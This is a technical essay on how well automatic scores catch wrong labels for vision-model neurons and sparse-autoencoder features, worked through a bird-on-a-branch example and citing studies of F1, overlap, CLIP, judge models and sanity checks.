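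Cammarata presents the essay as "a working hypothesis", and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His objection concerns the outlook for understanding whole models, so it doesn't settle whether the V-shape account of this one neuron is right. Researchers could test that account more easily, by measuring the neuron's response to V-shaped objects that resemble neither cats nor cars, and to cats and cars edited to have round outlines.

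## Whether the usual scores notice that the wrong region was described

Testing a neuron on a few pictures made for the purpose could settle a dispute about one label. Nobody can do that for 100,000 labels, so researchers rely on automatic scores to find the bad ones. Some of these scores barely drop when the neuron responds to a branch but the label names the bird sitting on it.

### Scoring "a bird" for the branch feature

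Suppose the branch feature is active on 100 photographs. All of them show a branch, and 90 also show a bird. A judge tests the label "a bird" on these and on 100 random photographs where the feature is inactive. None of the random photographs shows a branch, but ten show a bird. A perfect judge picks 90 active photographs and ten inactive ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90, so few researchers would consider rejecting the label.

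If the random photographs are replaced with 100 pictures of birds on water or on lawns, the judge picks all 100, so precision falls to 90/190 = 0.47 and F1 to 0.62. Researchers call such pictures hard negatives because they resemble the pictures that activate the unit but don't activate it themselves.

Hard negatives with birds don't reveal the error in the label "a bird perched on a branch", which is the kind that Ferrando and colleagues' explainer wrote. That label correctly excludes birds on water, so its F1 is 0.95 with either set of inactive photographs. It is wrong only on the ten photographs of empty branches, so a test would have to include more of those to lower the score.

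Suppose the feature is active on 40 patches of one photograph. The bird covers 60 patches, five of them active, so "a bird" gets an overlap score of 5/95 = 0.05. The branch covers 50 patches, 35 of them active, so "a branch" scores 35/55 = 0.64. If the bird and the branch share no patches and a segmentation model outlines both for the longer label, that label scores 40/110 = 0.36.

| Test | "a branch" | "a bird" | "a bird perched on a branch" |
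|---|---|---|---|
| F1, random inactive photographs | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| F1, inactive photographs of birds | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| F1, inactive photographs of birds, and half the active ones without a bird | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Overlap | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Overlap does well here because it counts patches, not because of its formula. Oikarinen and colleagues show that

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

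so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order when they use the same data. An overlap of 0.05 is the same as an F1 of 0.10. But when the data are patches, every inactive patch on the bird works as a hard negative, and the active photographs supply these patches without any search.

Still, the longer label's score of 0.36 would look good beside published averages of about 0.2. A researcher who has only that label wouldn't know that "a branch" would have scored 0.64. Overlap is also a poor measure of when a neuron is active, because researchers usually compute it only on the photographs that activate the neuron most. The label "grass" could get a perfect score for a neuron that responds to grass only near a dog.

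### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting labels they knew to be correct. For each label, they started with a list of the inputs that contain the correct concept. One test doubled the list by adding random inputs, which imitates a label that is too general. The other removed half the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Only five scores did so for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

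Recall never fell when the label became too general. Studies measure recall when they ask people whether a label fits the images that most activate a neuron. For example, "animal" fits the top images of a neuron for pets just as well as "pet" does. The experts who accepted 75% of Zhang and colleagues' labels answered a similar question, but about the marked region rather than the whole image.

Pearson correlation passed both tests on evenly sampled data, but failed when half of the inputs came from the top activations and half were random. With that sampling, the correlation fell for only 60% of neurons when the record became too general, compared with 99.9% with even sampling. On neurons whose concepts were known, its score for ranking correct labels above wrong ones also dropped from 0.88 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's original simulation test used this half-top, half-random sampling,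 and so did Chiaburu and colleagues.

In the bird example, suppose the whole collection has 10,000 photographs. The branch feature is active on 100 of them, and a tenth of the other 9,900 show a bird. The label "a bird" then produces 990 false alarms, and its F1 over the full collection is only 0.15. Random inactive photographs can therefore show that the label is wrong, but a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive photographs makes false alarms look rarer than they are. A researcher can keep the small sample and count each false alarm 99 times, though the estimate will be noisy. Switching to AUROC doesn't help, since it stays at 0.90 however rare the feature is.

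A score that passes these tests may still fail to expose a companion object. Oikarinen and colleagues mostly added wrong inputs at random, but birds appear most often where there are branches. They treat a misleading companion as a label that is too general, which is right if the collection contains enough photographs of birds away from branches. If it contains none, no score computed on its whole photographs can reveal the mistake.

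### Segmentation, word association and generated pictures

The overlap score also depends on the segmentation model, which was SAM 2 in Ferrando and colleagues' work. If such a model outlined only the bird for "a bird perched on a branch", the label would score 0.05 instead of 0.36. If it outlined only the branch, the label would score 0.64. The score also depends on the cut-off for "active", which Ferrando and colleagues set at zero. If only 15 of the 40 patches exceeded a stricter cut-off, all of them on the branch, the correct label's score would drop from 0.64 to 0.30, even though the feature and the label had not changed.

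CLIP similarity has a different weakness, because it gives high scores to words that are only related to the picture. One CLIP-based method replaced "elephant" with "elephant tree", a plant, probably because the plant's name contains the animal's. CLIP similarity can also barely change while labels improve. When Bouanani and colleagues gave their explainers comparison images, the labels' similarity to the activating images rose by only 1.0%, although InternVL3-38B's labels became over 18% better at predicting the features' activations.

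A label that names only the bird can still score well when the unit responds to the branch, because an image generator may add a branch unprompted. Suppose it adds one to seven of every ten pictures of "a bird", and none of the control photographs contains one. The other three pictures tie with the controls, so the AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. That is higher than the average of 0.79 that Ferrando and colleagues report for Gemma 3's heatmap labels at the middle layer, although "a bird perched on a branch" would score 1. The score can reveal that a label names only a companion of what activates the unit, but only when the generator leaves out what activates it, as happened with Bouanani and colleagues' pictures of spiders without webs.

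The choice of score can also decide which labelling method wins. Bouanani and colleagues compared several CLIP-based methods on four sets of units, choosing labels from the same fixed list:

- AUROC hardly separated the methods. Their averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.08.
- Mean activation on generated pictures, as a share of the unit's highest activation on real ones, favoured their own method. On ResNet-50, it reached 34%, compared with 28% for the weakest method.
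- The correlation between a unit's activations and another model's estimate of how well the label fits each real photograph favoured a rival method, Linear Explanations, by 27.6% to 24.2%.

Bouanani and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations has an advantage in the last test because it trains on estimates much like the ones used there. Their own method has a similar advantage on mean activation because it looks for what distinguishes the images that activate the neuron most strongly.

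Oikarinen and colleagues raise another problem with generated pictures, which is that the unlabelled control photographs may contain the concept too. Researchers therefore use scores that tolerate missing labels, but those scores tend to favour overly narrow descriptions of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score.

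### A judge with the explainer's habits

The judge in the bird example was perfect, but real judges are often the same model as the explainer. GPT-5.6-Terra was both explainer and judge in Gu and colleagues' study, as was GPT-4.1 in most of Meissen and colleagues' experiments and a Gemma model in Chiaburu and colleagues' work.

A judge that attends mainly to the bird can give the correct label too low a score. Suppose that, given "a branch", it misses the branch in 40 of the 90 photographs that also show a bird. Recall falls to 0.60 and F1 to 0.75. With random inactive photographs, the same judge still gives "a bird" an F1 of 0.90, so the wrong label scores higher than the correct one.

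How often this happens is unknown. Using a judge from another company may not help, since it could also tend to describe the main subject. A more direct check is to give the judge photographs in which people have already labeled the lawns, branches and walls, and count how many it misses.

### Measures that don't agree

Researchers also score the features themselves, without using any label. If these scores agreed with label scores, they could help show whether a feature was clear enough to label. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures across their 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset and found little agreement.

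Only one of the three strongly correlated pairs of measures was related in the way the researchers expected. The theory behind SAEs predicts that sparse features point in clearly different directions, but the sparser SAEs here had features whose directions overlapped more. This evidence is weaker than 27 combinations would normally provide, because sparsity was almost constant within each of the three types of SAE, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between the types.

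The more important disagreement is between the simulation score and the monosemanticity score, which correlated only weakly even though both are supposed to measure how interpretable a feature is. One combination had the study's highest monosemanticity, 0.106, but a simulation score of only 0.16. Another had the highest simulation score, 0.43, but a monosemanticity of 0.001. Good reconstruction did not ensure a high simulation score either. Every SAE reproduced at least 89% of the variation in the subject model's representations, yet the average simulation score was as low as 0.02.

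The way the monosemanticity score works may explain part of the gap. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, define it as

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where aₙ and aₘ are a unit's activations on two images, scaled from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is how similar another vision model finds the two images. The sums run over all pairs. A unit scores high if the images that activate it strongly look alike.

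The similarity is between whole images, so a clear branch feature could score low if its branches appear in very different scenes, or high because of the birds. When people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept, the score matched their choice 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 57% for units with nearly equal scores to 100% for those with the largest differences. But those people were also comparing whole images, so the agreement doesn't show that the score works for features that occupy part of a picture.

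Chiaburu and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs. A measure could be useless for choosing between SAEs and still help to find bad labels within one. Testing this would require comparing the scores, feature by feature, with labels that people had checked.

### Removing the object and looking again

Klotz and colleagues avoid written labels by matching SAE features to things people have already annotated in the photographs. For each annotation, such as "striped belly", they find the feature whose activity gives the highest F1. Because an SAE can split one concept among several features, they also build small groups of features. They pick the best feature, set aside the photographs it accounts for, and look for another that covers the rest. A group counts as active if any of its features is.

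A description could still get a high F1 by naming something that often appears alongside the right feature, so the researchers used the image model Flux2 to make two collections of paired pictures that differ in one thing. In synCUB, a bird keeps its pose and background but changes one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. In synCOCO, one kind of object disappears from a busy scene. A classifier and then a person checked the edits.

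Their score compares how often the matched features switch on or off:

TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

When an edit only removes something, the first term is zero. Suppose a researcher has matched the branch feature to "bird" with an F1 of 0.90. Removing the birds from 100 photographs would leave the feature active, so the TAPAScore would be 0. A real bird feature would switch off every time and score 1.

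The two tests often disagreed. With one common type of SAE (TopK) on bird photographs, the F1 match improved as the SAE grew, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs tested on synCUB, the two scores rose together. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single ones. Larger SAEs have more features, so there are more chances of a match that doesn't reflect what drives the feature. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their largest SAE had 4,096 features, half as many as Ferrando and colleagues' and a small fraction of Zhang and colleagues'.

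This is good evidence that a high F1, even against human annotations, doesn't establish what activates a feature. The evidence isn't directly about explainers, and it covers only things that someone has annotated. For example, bird datasets include detailed annotations of bellies and beaks but seldom of the branch a bird is sitting on.

### Random features with good scores

A useful score should also fall when there is nothing meaningful to find. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. With these controls, their matching score dropped clearly and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. A measure of how well an SAE preserves which images are close neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

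Label scores have a similar problem with SAEs more generally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values. The resulting SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs can get similar scores on a trained model and on one with random weights. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for language-model SAEs, found that the trained model did only slightly better on this score but clearly better on others, such as the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the models' internal representations (94% with the trained model and 84% with the random one).

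The labels in these results could still be correct, because even a random direction will be more active on some inputs than on others, and those inputs may share something that a label can describe. But a good score shows only that the label predicts the activations, which is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

### Searches, audits and model comparisons

A low score doesn't show whether the feature is unclear or the explainer explained it badly, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge about their own pipeline. The most practical check is to run the same pipeline on units with known meanings, as Meissen and colleagues did with glasses and beards.

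Filtering by score can therefore remove good features along with bad labels. Ferrando and colleagues kept the best of three labels for each feature, then discarded features whose label had an overlap below 0.2 or a mean synthetic activation below 0.3, which left about 5,000 of 7,690. This filter would remove the branch feature if its best label were "a bird", with an overlap of 0.05, but could keep it if the label were "a bird perched on a branch", with an overlap of 0.36.

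Ferrando and colleagues then searched the remaining labels for features that earlier researchers had considered unique to the vision model DINOv2. They found apparent depth and perspective features in Gemma 3's encoder too. The depth feature had the steering label "Blurred, out-of-focus background", followed by a remark about a sense of depth. If the explainer had instead named whatever was in front of the blur, the search would have missed the feature. They call the finding anecdotal, but anyone can check it by looking at the images. If the search had found nothing, there would have been no images to check, and the claim about DINOv2 would have seemed stronger than it was.

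Wrong labels do the most harm in audits, where researchers look for models that rely on the wrong things. For example, a classifier might recognise birds partly by the branches they perch on. If its branch feature is labelled "bird", this flaw looks like normal behaviour. Contextual bias is most likely to mislabel the background features that such an audit is meant to find.

Some audits depend less on labels. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that strongly influence a class but are seldom active on images of it. It found candidates for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. A wrong label can't make the search miss a feature, though someone still has to work out what the feature is. However, the method treats a feature that is both influential and often active on the class as a genuine cause, so it would accept branches as a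 cause of "bird" in any collection where most birds sit on them.

A labelling method can also be tested on known flaws. *LINE* (2026) shows its descriptions for six ImageNet classes, three of which depend heavily on misleading features according to an existing dataset, Salient ImageNet. Six examples are too few to establish how many flaws the method would miss.

Comparisons between models can also go wrong when their labels contain different errors. Two models might have the same branch feature, but if only one happens to have birds in its top images, the labels will wrongly differ. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that label scores for language-model SAEs changed more with the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the label than with the type of SAE. Researchers should therefore repeat the labelling with several sets of examples before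 attributing a difference to the models. This applies to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* and to Naghashyar and colleagues, whose pipelines write each label once and validate it in two short rounds.

### Testing a label against the marked region

In "fuzzing", a test already used for text, a judge reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. In an image version, half of the pictures would have the heatmap on the branch, where the feature is active, and the researcher would move it to the bird in the other half. The label "a branch" should fit only the pictures with the original heatmap, and "a bird" only those with the moved one.

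This would also reveal a judge that ignores the heatmap. Such a judge would give the same answer wherever the heatmap lay, so every label would score 50%, the same as guessing. In the usual detection test, a judge that attends only to the bird can approve a wrong label.

The false markings would have to look like real ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of language-model features, fail this requirement. For features of GPT-2, the inactive examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the active ones 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time when given the number of marks in the inactive examples. Language models given the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

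The judges may not have been counting marks, since a Llama model's accuracy stayed almost exactly the same when Chen gave both kinds of example matching marks. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. But when a rule that ignores labels does better than the judge, the test's scores can't show how much a label helped. Chen recommends publishing the best such rule's score next to the judge's.

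Another control is to shuffle the labels among features. On passages without these giveaways, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. With images too, shuffling the labels would show how much of the score came from the label. If the control moves the heatmap instead, the heatmap should keep its size, shape and range of intensities.

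A test of the marked region can't find a cause outside it. For example, it would miss that the grass neuron activates only when a dog is nearby. Testing labels for such units also requires hard negatives.
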